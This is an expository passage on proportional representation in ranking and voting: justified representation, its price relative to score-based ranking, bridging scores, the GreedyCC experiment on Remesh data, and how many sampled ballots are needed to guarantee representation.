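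Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) show in *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* how severe the conflict with JR can be. Suppose ten voters choose ten candidates. Nine voters each approve only one man, a different one for each voter, and the tenth approves nine women. JR entitles each voter to at least one candidate they approve, so all nine men must be chosen, which leaves room for only one woman.

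This is the worst case. As long as each gender has a candidate with at least one approval, some JR committee includes both genders. To find one, we can run the greedy procedure for JR until one place is left. If no group still has a claim, that place can go to the missing gender. If a group does have a claim, the voters must form k blocs of exactly n/k voters, each with its own candidate. We can then replace one bloc's candidate with a candidate of the missing gender whom at least one member of that bloc approves. At most n/k − 1 voters lose their representative, which is too few for a claim.

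Getting as close as possible to gender parity is harder. Elkind and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a JR committee with equal numbers of women and men exists, and even to approximate the smallest possible imbalance.

JR often needs only a few of the places. Suppose each voter approves each item independently with probability p. After s items are chosen, the expected share of voters who approve a given remaining item but none of the chosen ones is p(1 − p)^s. If this is below 1/k and there are very many voters, almost any s items already satisfy JR. For ten places, the value of p that requires the most items is about 0.24. Three items then leave a share of 0.105, just above the threshold of 0.1, but four leave only 0.08. In this model, half of the places are always enough for JR, so the other half can be used to correct any imbalance between women and men.

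Real voters do not approve items independently, and the groups they form make JR more demanding. Even when Elkind and colleagues simulated voters who approve items near them on a line or a map, greedy algorithms still usually satisfied JR with fewer than half of the places. EJR leaves less freedom because, in the original test case, it determines how many items each bloc gets, so only the choice of items within each bloc's share can produce gender parity.

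Revel and colleagues suggest another way to combine the two kinds of group. They keep JR as a requirement and let labelled groups influence the score that the ranking maximises, for example by scoring each comment by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. This gives labelled groups some influence over every position in the ranking that JR leaves open, but doesn't guarantee them any particular result.

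## Ranking by score while guaranteeing voters representation

A news site that highlights eight comments under an article usually has its own standard for choosing them. It may want civil comments, popular ones, or ones relevant to the article. Justified representation (JR) often leaves most of the places open, so the site can look for the highest-scoring set of comments among those that satisfy JR. Revel and colleagues give the problem a general form. Every comment i has a score f(i) of at least zero, and the task is to choose a set S of k comments that maximises

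total score = sum over all comments i in S of f(i),

on condition that S satisfies JR. Fair ranking with quotas has the same form, with a quota in place of JR.

Ranking by score alone can remove opinions that many people share. Revel and colleagues cite studies in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism. These classifiers use only the text, so their scores don't reflect how many users would be left with no comment they approve of.

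### What representation can cost

Revel and colleagues define the price of JR as

price = highest total score of any k comments / highest total score of any k comments that satisfy JR.

A price of 1 means that representation costs nothing, and a price of 2 means that it halves the score.

The price of JR has no upper limit when scores can be arbitrary. Suppose 80 users form eight blocs of ten, and each bloc approves only one comment, which no other bloc approves. A civility classifier gives each of these eight comments a score of 0.01, and gives eight comments that nobody approves a score of 1 each. If the ranking has eight places, JR requires all eight of the blocs' comments, so the total score is 0.08 instead of 8. The price is 100, and it would be higher if the blocs' comments had lower scores.

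The price is at most k if a comment that nobody approves always scores zero. As with the candidate of a missing gender in the previous section, any comment with at least one approval belongs to some set that satisfies JR. The highest-scoring comment therefore belongs to such a set, and no k comments can together score more than k times as much as it does. With ten places, JR could still reduce the score by 90%.

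Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Price of Justified Representation* that if the score is the number of approvals, the highest possible price is about √k/2 for large k. Suppose 1,000 users choose 100 comments, so JR protects groups of ten. One bloc of 100 users approves the same 100 comments, and the other 900 users form 90 blocs of ten, each with its own comment. The 100 most popular comments have 10,000 approvals. Under JR, 90 places must go to the small blocs, so the best total is 90 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 1,900. The price is 10,000/1,900 ≈ 5.3, close to √100/2 = 5. If the aim is instead to maximise the number of users who approve at least one selected comment, the price is always 1, because the Chamberlin–Courant rule maximises that number and also satisfies JR.

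Guaranteeing representation can't lower the total score much when users fall into a few groups, relative to the number of comments selected, that each agree on something. Suppose k comments are selected and there are γ groups, with γ smaller than k, and the members of each group all approve at least one comment in common. Revel and colleagues prove that, for any scoring rule, the highest total score possible without the guarantee is at most k/(k − γ) times the highest possible with it.

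To see why, choose one common comment for each group. Every user approves at least one of these comments, so any set of k comments that includes them satisfies JR. They take up at most γ places, which leaves room for at least the k − γ highest-scoring comments. The average score of those comments is at least the average of the best k, so their total is at least (k − γ)/k of the best possible total.

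With eight places and two groups, the bound is 8/6, or 1.33. Each group gets one place for its common comment, the other six places go to the highest-scoring comments, and the site keeps at least three quarters of the score. The bound is reached if eight comments score 1 while the groups' common comments score 0 and are the only ones that users approve, because the total score is then 8 without the representation requirement and 6 with it. With three places, the site could lose two thirds of the score by representing the same two groups.

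Few real groups are unanimous about a comment, so Revel and colleagues also study users whose rankings are noisy copies of their group's typical ranking. In this Mallows model, each additional pair of comments that a ranking orders differently from the typical one multiplies the ranking's probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two groups, 100 comments and ten places, and each user approves their 25 favourite comments. With 95% probability, the price is then at most 1.25 if φ is 0.8, the same limit as under perfect agreement, and at most 2.5 if φ is 0.9. In simulations, the price was close to 1 when group members had similar rankings. It rose as their rankings became less alike, then fell again when large groups that approved the same comment became rare.

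### Scores that reward agreement across groups

Some platforms use a bridging score, which favours comments that appeal to people who usually disagree. A simple version, called maximin diverse approval, is a comment's approval rate in the group that likes it least. If 70% of left-leaning users and 40% of right-leaning users approve a comment, its score is 0.4. Revel and colleagues cite research in which comments with diverse approval tended to be less toxic and more informative than those with the most engagement. Facebook has used bridging to rank comments, and X uses it to select Community Notes, which are users' explanations attached to misleading posts.

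The score for Community Notes does not need labelled groups. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes a model that predicts how a user will rate a note:

predicted rating = overall average + user's generosity + note's helpfulness + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

X estimates all these numbers from the ratings. If one side likes a note and the other dislikes it, the last term accounts for most of the difference, so the note's helpfulness stays low. To appear publicly, a note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40, a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and several other conditions to be met. The helpfulness estimate starts low, as if every note already had about nine ratings of zero. A note that users rate 0.5 higher than the other terms predict therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

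X publishes only about 9% of notes. A supportive rating from someone who shares a note's viewpoint can lower the note's estimated helpfulness. Laprevotte points out that nobody has formally characterised what bridging guarantees.

Bridging does not guarantee JR. In an example from Revel and colleagues, 12 users choose three comments, so JR protects groups of four. All six users on the left approve comment 1, and all six on the right approve comment 2. One user on each side also approves comments 3, 4 and 5. Comments 1 and 2 each have support on only one side, so their maximin score is 0, while the other three score 1/6 each. The highest-scoring set is therefore 3, 4 and 5, although ten of the 12 users approve none of them. JR requires comments 1 and 2, which leaves room for only one of the others and reduces the total score from 3/6 to 1/6. The price of JR is the ratio of these totals, 3,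 which is the most that k/(k − γ) allows here.

Revel and colleagues also imagine a platform for fans of the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts that appeal to both sides are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, a bridging score may fill the page with those posts. They consider it plausible that bridging in politics makes moderate comments more visible while leaving people with stronger ideological views unrepresented.

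### An approximate method

Finding the highest-scoring set that satisfies JR is NP-hard. When the score is the number of approvals, Elkind and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a score within a factor of k^(1/2 − ε) of the best, for any ε above zero. An integer programme can solve small cases exactly. For large platforms, Revel and colleagues suggest an approximate method, GreedyCC. It first runs the greedy procedure for JR, stopping as soon as no comment has n/k approvals from users who are still unrepresented. It then fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments.

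The first stage ignores scores, so if either of two comments would satisfy the same group's claim to representation, GreedyCC selects the one that more unrepresented users approve, even if the other scores much higher.

Whether eight comments satisfy JR does not depend on their order. If the site puts the first-stage comments at the top, in the order they were selected, every prefix of the list satisfies JR, because the earlier proof for the greedy procedure works for any number of places. If the site sorts all eight comments by score instead, a group's only comment may come last.

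### The Remesh experiment

Revel and colleagues tested GreedyCC on data from Remesh, a platform that governments, companies and charities use to collect opinions. In two sessions in the summer of 2024, representative samples of about 300 Americans answered ten questions about campus protests and the right to assemble. Each question had between 105 and 310 participants and about as many comments. Each participant voted on only a few comments, so Remesh estimated the probability that they would approve of each of the others. Revel and colleagues counted a probability above 0.5 as an approval.

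For each question, they selected eight comments by three scores. Engagement was the number of approvals. Diverse approval was the lowest approval rate among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants. The third score averaged Perspective API's ratings of seven qualities, including reasoning, respect and curiosity. Perspective API is a set of text classifiers by Google's Jigsaw that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* have used for their comments. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026.

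A user counts as unrepresented if they approve none of the eight comments. Revel and colleagues report these averages:

| Score | Original sets that satisfied JR | Unrepresented users, original set | Unrepresented users, GreedyCC | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

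The results for individual questions give slightly different averages for Perspective API, with 5% of users originally unrepresented and a price of 1.12.

These prices measure the loss from using GreedyCC, which can be larger than the true price of JR. All ten original Perspective sets satisfied JR, so the true price for Perspective scores was 1 on every question. If we also set the price to 1 for the other scores wherever the original set satisfied JR, the averages for engagement and diverse approval both fall to about 1.03. A site can avoid unnecessary losses by checking the highest-scoring set first and running GreedyCC only if that set violates JR.

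The small losses in score fit the theory for users in a few groups. The first stage of GreedyCC never needed more than two comments, which left at least six of the eight places for the highest-scoring ones. On a question about how to limit inappropriate protests, GreedyCC changed only one comment in the engagement set, replacing a request for more police with "Crowd control; dialogue", and the share of unrepresented users fell from 12% to 1%. The original set already satisfied JR, so this improvement came from GreedyCC selecting comments that represent many new users.

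GreedyCC did not always reduce the share of unrepresented users. On the question of what should guide administrators' handling of protests, it left the share unchanged for engagement and diverse approval, and raised it from 0% to 1% for Perspective API.

The good result for Perspective API is surprising because its classifiers do not consider votes. With eight places, a group needs at least 12.5% of users to have a claim to representation, and the Perspective sets never left more than 9% of users unrepresented. Revel and colleagues suggest that comments chosen for qualities such as reasoning and respect may appeal to more kinds of people than comments chosen by a score that bridges three political groups. They also suggest that Remesh may predict more approvals for longer comments, which tend to score higher on Perspective API. If so, part of the good result comes from how Remesh predicts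 votes.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, object that JR determines only one or two of the eight places and guarantees nothing about the rest. They test a balanced version in which each selected comment can represent only about n/k users. Suppose eight comments must be selected for 80 users, and 60 of the users approve the same comment. GreedyCC selects it and counts all 60 as represented. The balanced method assigns only ten of the 60 to it, so the other 50 can still influence later choices. Another version also tries to avoid selecting comments with similar approval patterns.

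On the more controversial Remesh questions, methods that guarantee representation left the fewest users unrepresented when only a few comments were selected. Ranking by bridging did better than ranking by engagement, which was no better than random selection and sometimes worse. When more comments were selected, a method that only maximised variety could do better than justified representation (JR).

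Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on data from a virtual citizens' assembly in the United Kingdom, where every participant had rated every opinion in their group. The advantage over engagement reappeared when at least two opinions were selected, so it does not depend entirely on Remesh's predictions. But each group had only five people and five opinions, and the data lacked the political labels needed to test bridging.

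Both teams re-ranked old comments, so their results do not show how people would react to the new lists. Revel and colleagues recommend testing the method on a live platform. The platform would also have to decide whose approvals count, because the threshold n/k is much higher if n includes all users instead of only those who saw the post.

### When a group's items differ in quality

JR guarantees a group an approved item but sets no standard for its quality. Boehmer and colleagues give every item a quality between 0 and 1, which may represent relevance, merit or the chance that a project succeeds. In one example, nine voters form three parties of three, and one party approves three items of quality 1 and one of quality 0.1. With four places, each party is entitled to one, but a committee can satisfy JR by giving this party only the item of quality 0.1.

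Boehmer and colleagues strengthen JR in two ways. Both apply to groups of at least n/k voters who all approve a common item.

- Value-based JR requires that the selected items approved by anyone in the group have a total quality at least as high as that of the best item they all approve.
- Threshold-based JR requires that at least one selected item approved by someone in the group be at least as good as the best item they all approve.

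Another party in the example approves one item of quality 1 and three of quality 0.5. Selecting two of the items of quality 0.5 satisfies the value-based version but not the threshold-based one. The value-based version makes sense if quality adds up, as when two projects that each have a 50% chance of success produce one successful project on average. The threshold-based version is better for a search engine that later discards documents of low relevance.

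Stronger axioms for larger groups, such as EJR, have similar variants, but sometimes no committee satisfies threshold-based EJR. Suppose two voters choose a committee of two items. Each approves a different item of quality 1, and both approve two other items of quality 0.1. At the higher quality level, each voter is entitled to their own item, which fills the committee. At the lower level, the voters agree on two items, so at least one of them should have two approved items in the committee, but each has only one. A committee satisfying value-based EJR always exists, but finding one is NP-hard.

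A fast method always achieves threshold-based PJR. Each voter receives k/n credits, and selecting an item uses one credit, shared among its supporters. The method first considers only the highest-quality items and selects any whose supporters have enough credits left between them. It then lowers the required quality step by step.

### Reducing claims to low-quality items

These requirements improve what a group receives, but they do not limit how much quality is lost by representing groups that agree only on poor items. Suppose ten voters fill ten places. One voter approves ten items of quality 1, and each of the other nine approves a single, different item of quality 0.01. JR entitles every voter to an item they approve, so the best committee has a total quality of 1.09 instead of 10. As the quality of the poor items approaches zero, the loss approaches a factor of ten, or k in general.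 This matches Revel and colleagues' bound, since every item has at least one supporter.

Boehmer and colleagues therefore also study weaker claims for groups that share only low-quality items. To claim an item of quality h, a group needs at least

(n/k) × (1/h)

voters. An item of quality 0.5 requires twice as many supporters as one of quality 1. For several items, the required numbers add up.

There is always a committee that satisfies these reduced claims and has at least three quarters of the highest possible total quality. To prove this, let an item of quality h cost 1/h credits, and give the voters k credits in total. Suppose they buy t items, and the best remaining items fill the other k − t places. Let H be the highest possible total quality of k items, and suppose that none of the bought items is in the set that achieves it, since any overlap only helps.

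The k − t items added at the end have a total quality of at least H × (k − t)/k. The bought items cost at most k credits, so their average cost is at most k/t. The average of h is at least 1 divided by the average of 1/h, so their average quality is at least t/k, and their total quality at least t²/k. Adding the two amounts gives

total quality ≥ H − t × (H − t)/k.

The product t × (H − t) is largest when t = H/2, so the loss is at most H²/(4k). No item has a quality above 1, so H is at most k and the loss is at most a quarter of H.

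No better general guarantee is possible. Suppose 101 voters fill two places. One hundred approve an item of quality 0.51, and the last voter approves two items of quality 1. Claiming the weaker item takes 50.5/0.51, or just over 99, voters, so its 100 supporters are enough and the committee must include it. The total quality is then 1.51, just over three quarters of the possible 2.

The guarantee weakens voters' representation. In the example with ten voters, it would take 100 supporters to claim an item of quality 0.01, so nine voters lose their claims. The committee may then consist entirely of the first voter's ten items, which gives it the highest possible quality but leaves 90% of the voters with nothing.

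### Merit again

Reducing claims in this way resembles allocating exposure by merit, and Saito and Joachims' objection that nobody had justified the exact proportion applies here too. Boehmer and colleagues can answer it when quality is a probability of success. Twenty supporters of a project with a 50% chance of success can expect the same total benefit as ten supporters of a project certain to succeed. But no similar calculation justifies giving supporters of a comment with a civility score of 0.5 half a claim.

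Biased scores are a problem for both approaches. If a classifier lowers the scores of comments in one dialect by 20%, a group that agrees on such a comment needs 25% more members to claim a place for it. Under ordinary JR, the group's claim depends only on approvals, so classifier errors don't affect it. Boehmer and colleagues leave the effect of inaccurate quality scores to future research.

However, job applicants lose attention under exposure by merit because of an estimate of their own relevance, whereas voters lose representation under reduced claims because of the quality of the items on offer, which may be outside their control. For example, residents who want a playground would have a weaker claim if the only proposal for one were badly planned, even if their number stayed the same.

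The case for reducing claims is therefore strongest where guaranteeing representation greatly lowers the score and quality has a clear meaning, such as the chance that a public project succeeds. The case is weak for comment sections like those on Remesh, where ordinary JR lowered the score by only a few per cent.

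## What a random sample of people and issues can settle

The proportional voting rules in the previous sections assume a complete profile, but a survey or search engine usually has answers from only some people on some questions. Qiu's framework, representative social choice, treats a collective decision as a conclusion drawn from a random sample of such answers. This sampling actually happens, whereas FA*IR uses hypothetical coin flips to judge a finished list.

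### Decisions from sampled answers

The framework has four parts:

- Issues are questions that need a collective answer. There may be infinitely many, and each has a probability that reflects its importance.
- The population is a distribution of individuals, each with a preference on every issue.
- The sample consists of pairs of an individual and an issue. Each draw picks an issue according to its importance, picks a random individual, and records that person's preference on that issue alone.
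- The outcome space is the set of permitted outcomes. An outcome answers every issue, and the decision must be one of those permitted.

Qiu applies this model to juries, legislatures and company boards, and to the training of language models on the preferences of human evaluators.

If all issues are yes-or-no questions, majority vote chooses the permitted outcome that agrees with the most sampled answers. Suppose a council must build both a bridge and the road leading to it, or neither, and the two issues are equally important. If 60% of residents want the bridge and 45% want the road, building both agrees with 52.5% of their answers, and building neither agrees with 47.5%. With a large enough sample, majority vote will almost certainly choose to build both, although most residents oppose the road.

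### How many answers are enough

The population utility of an outcome is the probability that it agrees with a random individual on a random issue. Its sample utility is the share of sampled answers that it agrees with. Qiu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most ε for every permitted outcome at once, if the sample contains at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

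answers. Here c is a constant that Qiu leaves unspecified, and V is the VC dimension of the outcome space, a measure of its flexibility.

For a single outcome fixed before sampling, a simpler bound is enough. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the average of t independent observations between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2tε²). For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, 738 observations are enough.

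Majority vote, however, picks the outcome that fits the sample best, and the more outcomes there are, the more likely one of them fits by luck. The union bound accounts for this by adding the error probabilities of all outcomes. Ten unrelated yes-or-no issues have 1,024 possible outcomes, which raises the requirement to 2,125 answers. With 100 such issues, there are 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes and the requirement is 14,601.

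The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this reasoning to infinite outcome spaces. It is the largest number of issues for which the space contains every combination of yes and no. It is 100 for 100 unrelated issues, but 1 for the bridge and the road, because the answer on one determines the answer on the other.

An outcome space can be infinite and still have a low VC dimension. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) place issues on a line, such as a scale from rapid progress to precaution, and look for an interval of issues that people broadly approve of. For any two issues, an interval can include both, neither, or either one alone. But with three issues, no interval can include the outer two and leave out the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

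Once the sample is large enough, majority vote comes within 2ε of the best possible population utility. The best outcome for the population has a sample utility at most ε below its population utility. The outcome that majority vote chooses has a sample utility at least as high, and its population utility is at most ε below its sample utility.

### When issues have three or more options

When an issue has three or more options, each individual ranks them, and the outcome is also a ranking. Majority vote is then no longer well defined, because a sampled ranking can partly agree with an outcome. Qiu instead uses scoring mechanisms, which rate how well each outcome matches each sampled ranking and choose the outcome with the highest average score. With N options per issue, Qiu's bound requires a sample size proportional to the number of issues times N log N.

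Scoring mechanisms come close to the best average score, but they cannot have every property one might want. If each issue has at least three options and every combination of rankings is permitted, no mechanism that uses sampled answers can meet all of these conditions:

- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers x to y, the mechanism does not choose an outcome that could be changed to match this preference just by swapping x and y.
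- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how people compare x with y.
- Convergence: unless the population is split exactly evenly between x and y, the mechanism settles on one order.

Each condition has to hold only with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which also requires that no voter be a dictator. Qiu does not need that condition, because a mechanism that receives anonymous answers cannot single anyone out. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs whose members have identical preferences. No two options can then tie, so by convergence, once the sample is large enough, the mechanism acts like an ordinary voting rule with one voter per bloc, and Arrow's theorem applies.

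More data cannot resolve a cycle in majority preferences. Suppose a third of the population ranks three options in the order x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y. Two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, and a larger sample would only give more accurate estimates of their sizes.

Restricting the outcome space can sometimes remove the impossibility. Qiu calls the order "x above y" privileged if swapping x and y in any permitted outcome that has y above x gives another permitted outcome. The impossibility remains if the privileged orders on some issue form a cycle of at least three options, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. For this result, the independence and convergence conditions apply only to pairs of options that can be swapped in both directions.

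Qiu's example is a jury that recommends acquittal, community service or prison for three defendants. A stole $5,000 in a burglary, B stole $50,000 in another, and C committed fraud. The jury may not treat A more harshly than B, so it can always make its recommendation for A more lenient but not always more severe. The privileged orders for A therefore all favour the more lenient option and form no cycle. C's case is unrelated to the others, so the jury may rank C's options in any order. The privileged orders for C therefore form a cycle, and the impossibility applies. For issues without such cycles, Qiu shows that some outcome spaces escape the impossibility, but whether all do is an open question.

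### The same problem in learning to rank

Learning to rank has nearly the same structure:

| Representative social choice | Learning to rank |
|---|---|
| Issue | Query |
| Options on an issue | Documents for a query |
| Individual | User |
| Importance of an issue | Frequency of a query |
| Outcome space | Model class: all the rankings the model can learn to produce |
| Majority vote or scoring mechanism | Empirical risk minimisation |
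| Population utility | Expected ranking quality on new queries |

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Majority vote is empirical risk minimisation with a loss of 1 for every sampled answer that the outcome contradicts. A model class restricts outcomes as the rule about the bridge and the road does. For example, a model that scores documents by their features must give two documents with identical features the same score, whatever users think of them.

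Singh and Joachims's learning-to-rank algorithm, FAIR-PG-RANK, averages gain and disparity over the training queries because the averages over all queries are unknown. A model may divide exposure fairly on the training queries but unfairly on new ones, so its fairness has to generalise, as its gain does.

The match is not exact, because Singh and Joachims assume a relevance label for every document of a sampled query, whereas Qiu records one person's answer. In Qiu's yes-or-no setting, the closest equivalent of an issue is whether a single document is relevant to a query.

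### Large samples and permanent minorities

Qiu's bounds ensure that a decision made from a sample is nearly as good as one made with complete information. Whether the decision is fair to minorities depends on the objective, which here is average agreement.

Suppose there are 100 equally important yes-or-no issues, every combination of answers is permitted, and the same 30% of people disagree with the other 70% on all of them. With complete information, majority vote sides with the 70% on every issue, so the average agreement is 0.7 and the minority wins none. Letting the minority decide 30 issues, its proportional share, would lower the average agreement to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

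The minority wins more issues when the sample is smaller. If the sample has exactly one answer per issue, the minority wins 30% of issues on average, as it would under random dictatorship. With three answers per issue it wins 22%, with eleven it wins 8%, and with 101 it wins almost none.

Blair and colleagues' objective for finding common ground has the same effect. They maximise net agreement, which is the number of voters who approve an issue minus the number who do not, added up over the sampled issues in the interval. If 60 of 100 voters approve only the left half of the line and the other 40 approve only the right half, each issue on the left contributes +20 and each issue on the right contributes −20. The best interval is then the left half, which contains nothing that the 40 approve.

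A different rule could not solve this with the same data. To compensate permanent losers, a rule needs data showing that the same people keep losing. If each sampled person gives an opinion on only one issue, the population above produces the same data as one where a different random 30% dissents on each issue. In that second population, everyone gets their way about 70% of the time, so nobody needs compensation.

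### Why single answers cannot secure justified representation

The same loss of information makes it impossible to guarantee justified representation (JR). Suppose voters choose two of the items a, b, c and d, and each sampled person says only whether they approve one randomly chosen item. Consider three possible populations:

| Population | Half of the voters approve | The other half approve | Committees that violate JR |
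|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c, d | a and b; c and d |
| 2 | a, c | b, d | a and c; b and d |
| 3 | a, d | b, c | a and d; b and c |

With two places on the committee, half of the voters are enough to claim one, so the committee must include an item from each pair. Every item has exactly 50% approval in all three populations, so the sampled answers have the same distribution in each and cannot be used to identify the population. But each of the six possible committees violates JR in one of the three. If the population is picked at random, any method will fail with probability 1/3, even with unlimited data.

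*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne et al., 2022) gives a similar example in which half the voters approve only item 1 and the other half approve items 2 and 3. A committee of two must include item 1, even though all three items have the same 50% approval.

Asking each person about two items would be enough in both examples. In the four-item example, half of the voters approve both a and b in population 1, and nobody does in the other two populations. Larger committees can require asking each person about more items. Halpern and colleagues construct an election with six places and seven important items, where a third of the voters approve each item and a ninth approve each pair. JR requires one particular item, but only questions about at least three items at once can reveal which. If the seven items are hidden among m items in total and the organisers choose all questions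 in advance, the number of questions they need grows at least as fast as m³.

Sorting by relevance avoids this problem because a ranking's expected discounted gain depends only on the share of users who approve each item. Exposure by merit also depends only on these shares. In the three populations above, every ranking of the four items has the same expected gain. But if a and b come first, half of the users in population 1 find nothing they want in the top two places, while everyone in the other two populations finds something.

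### What full ballots allow

A full ballot records one person's answers on all the items, so it shows which items the same person approves, and single answers do not. The earlier check for JR requires that, for each item outside the committee, the share q of the population that approves the item but nothing in the committee is below 1/k. A random sample of t ballots can be used to estimate each q, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that an estimate is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2tε²).

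If the committee is fixed before the sampling, there are at most m shares to estimate for m items. By the union bound, all the estimates are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

t ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

If the organisers choose the committee from the sample itself, the estimates must be accurate for every committee they might have chosen. With B possible committees, the requirement becomes

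t ≥ (ln(2m/δ) + ln B) / (2ε²).

For 200 items, ten places, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, about 1,800 voters are enough for a committee fixed beforehand and about 9,300 for one chosen using the sample. The second sample is only about five times as large, despite there being about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible committees, because the formula uses the logarithm of that number. Neither formula depends on population size, so the same sample sizes are enough for a town or a continent, as long as the voters are sampled at random.

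If the committee satisfies JR on the sample, all the estimates are below 10%, so the true shares are below 15%. The committee therefore protects every group of at least 15% of the population whose members all approve a common item. Groups of between 10% and 15%, which JR on the whole population would also protect, may get nothing they approve.

The organisers can also choose a committee by any method and then test it on 1,800 new voters. They can be 95% confident that the committee satisfies JR in the population if the highest estimate is below 5%, and that it violates JR if the highest estimate is 15% or more. A result in between is inconclusive. Kehne (2026), in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals*, points out that no fixed number of ballots can settle every case, because the true share may be arbitrarily close to the threshold.

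The same calculation works for rankings. To cover every prefix of a ten-item list, the estimates must also be accurate for all smaller committees. There are far fewer of these than committees of ten, so about a dozen more ballots are enough. The greedy procedure for JR then gives a ranking in which the first r items represent every cohesive group with at least 1/r + 0.05 of the population.

*Proportionally Fair Clustering* similarly uses a random sample to place clinics and other centres. A sample whose size grows roughly as k³ approximately preserves proportional fairness for k centres.

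### Unlimited items and random panels

The formulas above need a finite number of items, but people could write an almost unlimited number of statements about a topic. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write a list of k statements that represents the participants' opinions. It replaces the number of items with the VC dimension of people's preferences over statements. If people either approve a statement or don't, this is the size, d, of the largest group in which every possible subset has a statement that everyone in the subset approves and no one else in the group does. If people and statements are points in three dimensions, and people like nearby statements, d is 4. For statements of 50 words from a vocabulary of a million, d is at most about 1,000.

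To write each statement, the model has to read the opinions of only k⁴ × (d + log(k/δ)) randomly chosen people, up to a constant factor, no matter how many take part. The process still predicts how every participant would rate the result. With high probability, the list satisfies a stricter version of JR in which each statement represents an equal share of the participants.

In a pilot study, Fish and colleagues used the opinions of 100 US residents on abortion to produce five statements, then tested them on 100 new people. They assigned 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This result is encouraging, but the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover it because the first group was much smaller than the theory requires. With k as the number of statements, k⁴ alone is 625.

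Other fairness guarantees carry over from a sample to the population. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) study random panels of citizens that divide a budget among m projects. They assume that each person's satisfaction changes gradually with the amounts spent. If the panel's decision is in the core for its own members, meaning that no group of them could do better with its share of the budget, it is approximately in the core for the whole population. The required panel size grows as (m log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² and does not depend on population size. A panel that instead maximises its members' total satisfaction also nearly maximises the population's, but its decision may still neglect a minority.

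### Protecting groups exactly at the threshold

Protecting every cohesive group of 10% requires many more voters. The greedy procedure meets the stricter Droop quota, so for any given item outside the committee, at most 1/11 of the sampled voters approve that item but nothing in the committee. This is 1/110 below the 10% threshold, and setting ε to that margin in the formula for 200 items gives a sample of about 282,000 voters.

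In general, this margin is 1/(k(k + 1)), and ln B grows roughly as k log m, so the required sample grows roughly as k⁵ log m. Kehne finds the same growth for sampled versions of proportional approval voting (PAV) and several other rules. A new rule reduces this to k⁴ log m, apart from logarithmic factors in k. It chooses a committee using rough estimates of PAV scores, then improves it with swaps of fewer and fewer items. There are far fewer possible swaps than committees, so comparing swaps accurately takes fewer ballots. The committee also satisfies EJR+, a stronger requirement than JR. However, the new rule's bound includes the ninth power of log k, which for ten places outweighs the factor of k that the rule removes.

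Kehne also proves that some elections require a sample that grows at least as fast as k³. With ten places (k = 10), such an election has eleven blocs that each want a different item. One bloc has 10% of the voters and the others have 9% each, so only the largest has a claim under JR. The best method is to choose the ten items with the most support in the sample, which fails if the largest bloc's item has the least. A random choice of ten items would include the right one ten times out of eleven, so the large sample is needed only when organisers want a very low risk of failure.

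Elections this evenly balanced should be rare, and a single popular item greatly reduces the number of voters needed. Suppose half of the sampled voters approve one item. The greedy procedure first selects an item with at least that much support, so at most half of the voters still lack an approved item when it fills the other nine places. Each of those nine selections gains at least as many new voters as any unselected item could add at the end, so an unselected item could add at most a tenth of that half, or 5%. An error of 0.05 is then small enough to guarantee JR exactly, and 9,300 voters suffice instead of 282,000.

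No sample size can guarantee JR with the Droop quota in every election. Suppose ten voters fill two places and form blocs of three, three and four, each supporting a different item. The quota is 10/3, so only the bloc of four is entitled to representation. If the organisers collect nine ballots and the missing one comes from that bloc, each bloc has three ballots and the organisers cannot tell which is entitled. In a large population, the entitled bloc can be so slightly larger than the others that any given sample would probably miss the difference. The same problem affects proportionality for solid coalitions, the standard for ranked ballots, when it uses the Droop quota.

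In practice, much smaller samples may be enough. Kehne drew between 10 and 250 ballots at a time from five participatory budgeting elections in Warsaw and Amsterdam, chosen because proportionality seemed hard to achieve there. The rules with proven guarantees satisfied JR and EJR+ with far fewer ballots than the theory requires. Sequential PAV, which has no such guarantee, often did as well as PAV. The method of equal shares, in which voters buy items from equal budgets, often needed more ballots than rules that maximise a score.

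These voters had a limited list of projects to consider, 53 in one of the Warsaw elections. Full ballots are much harder to collect for a search engine. If a query has 200 documents, 9,300 full ballots would require 1.86 million relevance judgements for that query alone.

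## Missing votes, biased clicks and unrepresentative annotators

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that organisers draw people at random and get complete ballots from them. Ranking systems rarely have such data. Search engines learn from clicks, which depend on what users saw. Discussion platforms collect only a few votes from each participant. Language model developers rely on hired annotators, who may differ from the model's eventual users.

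### Correcting clicks for position

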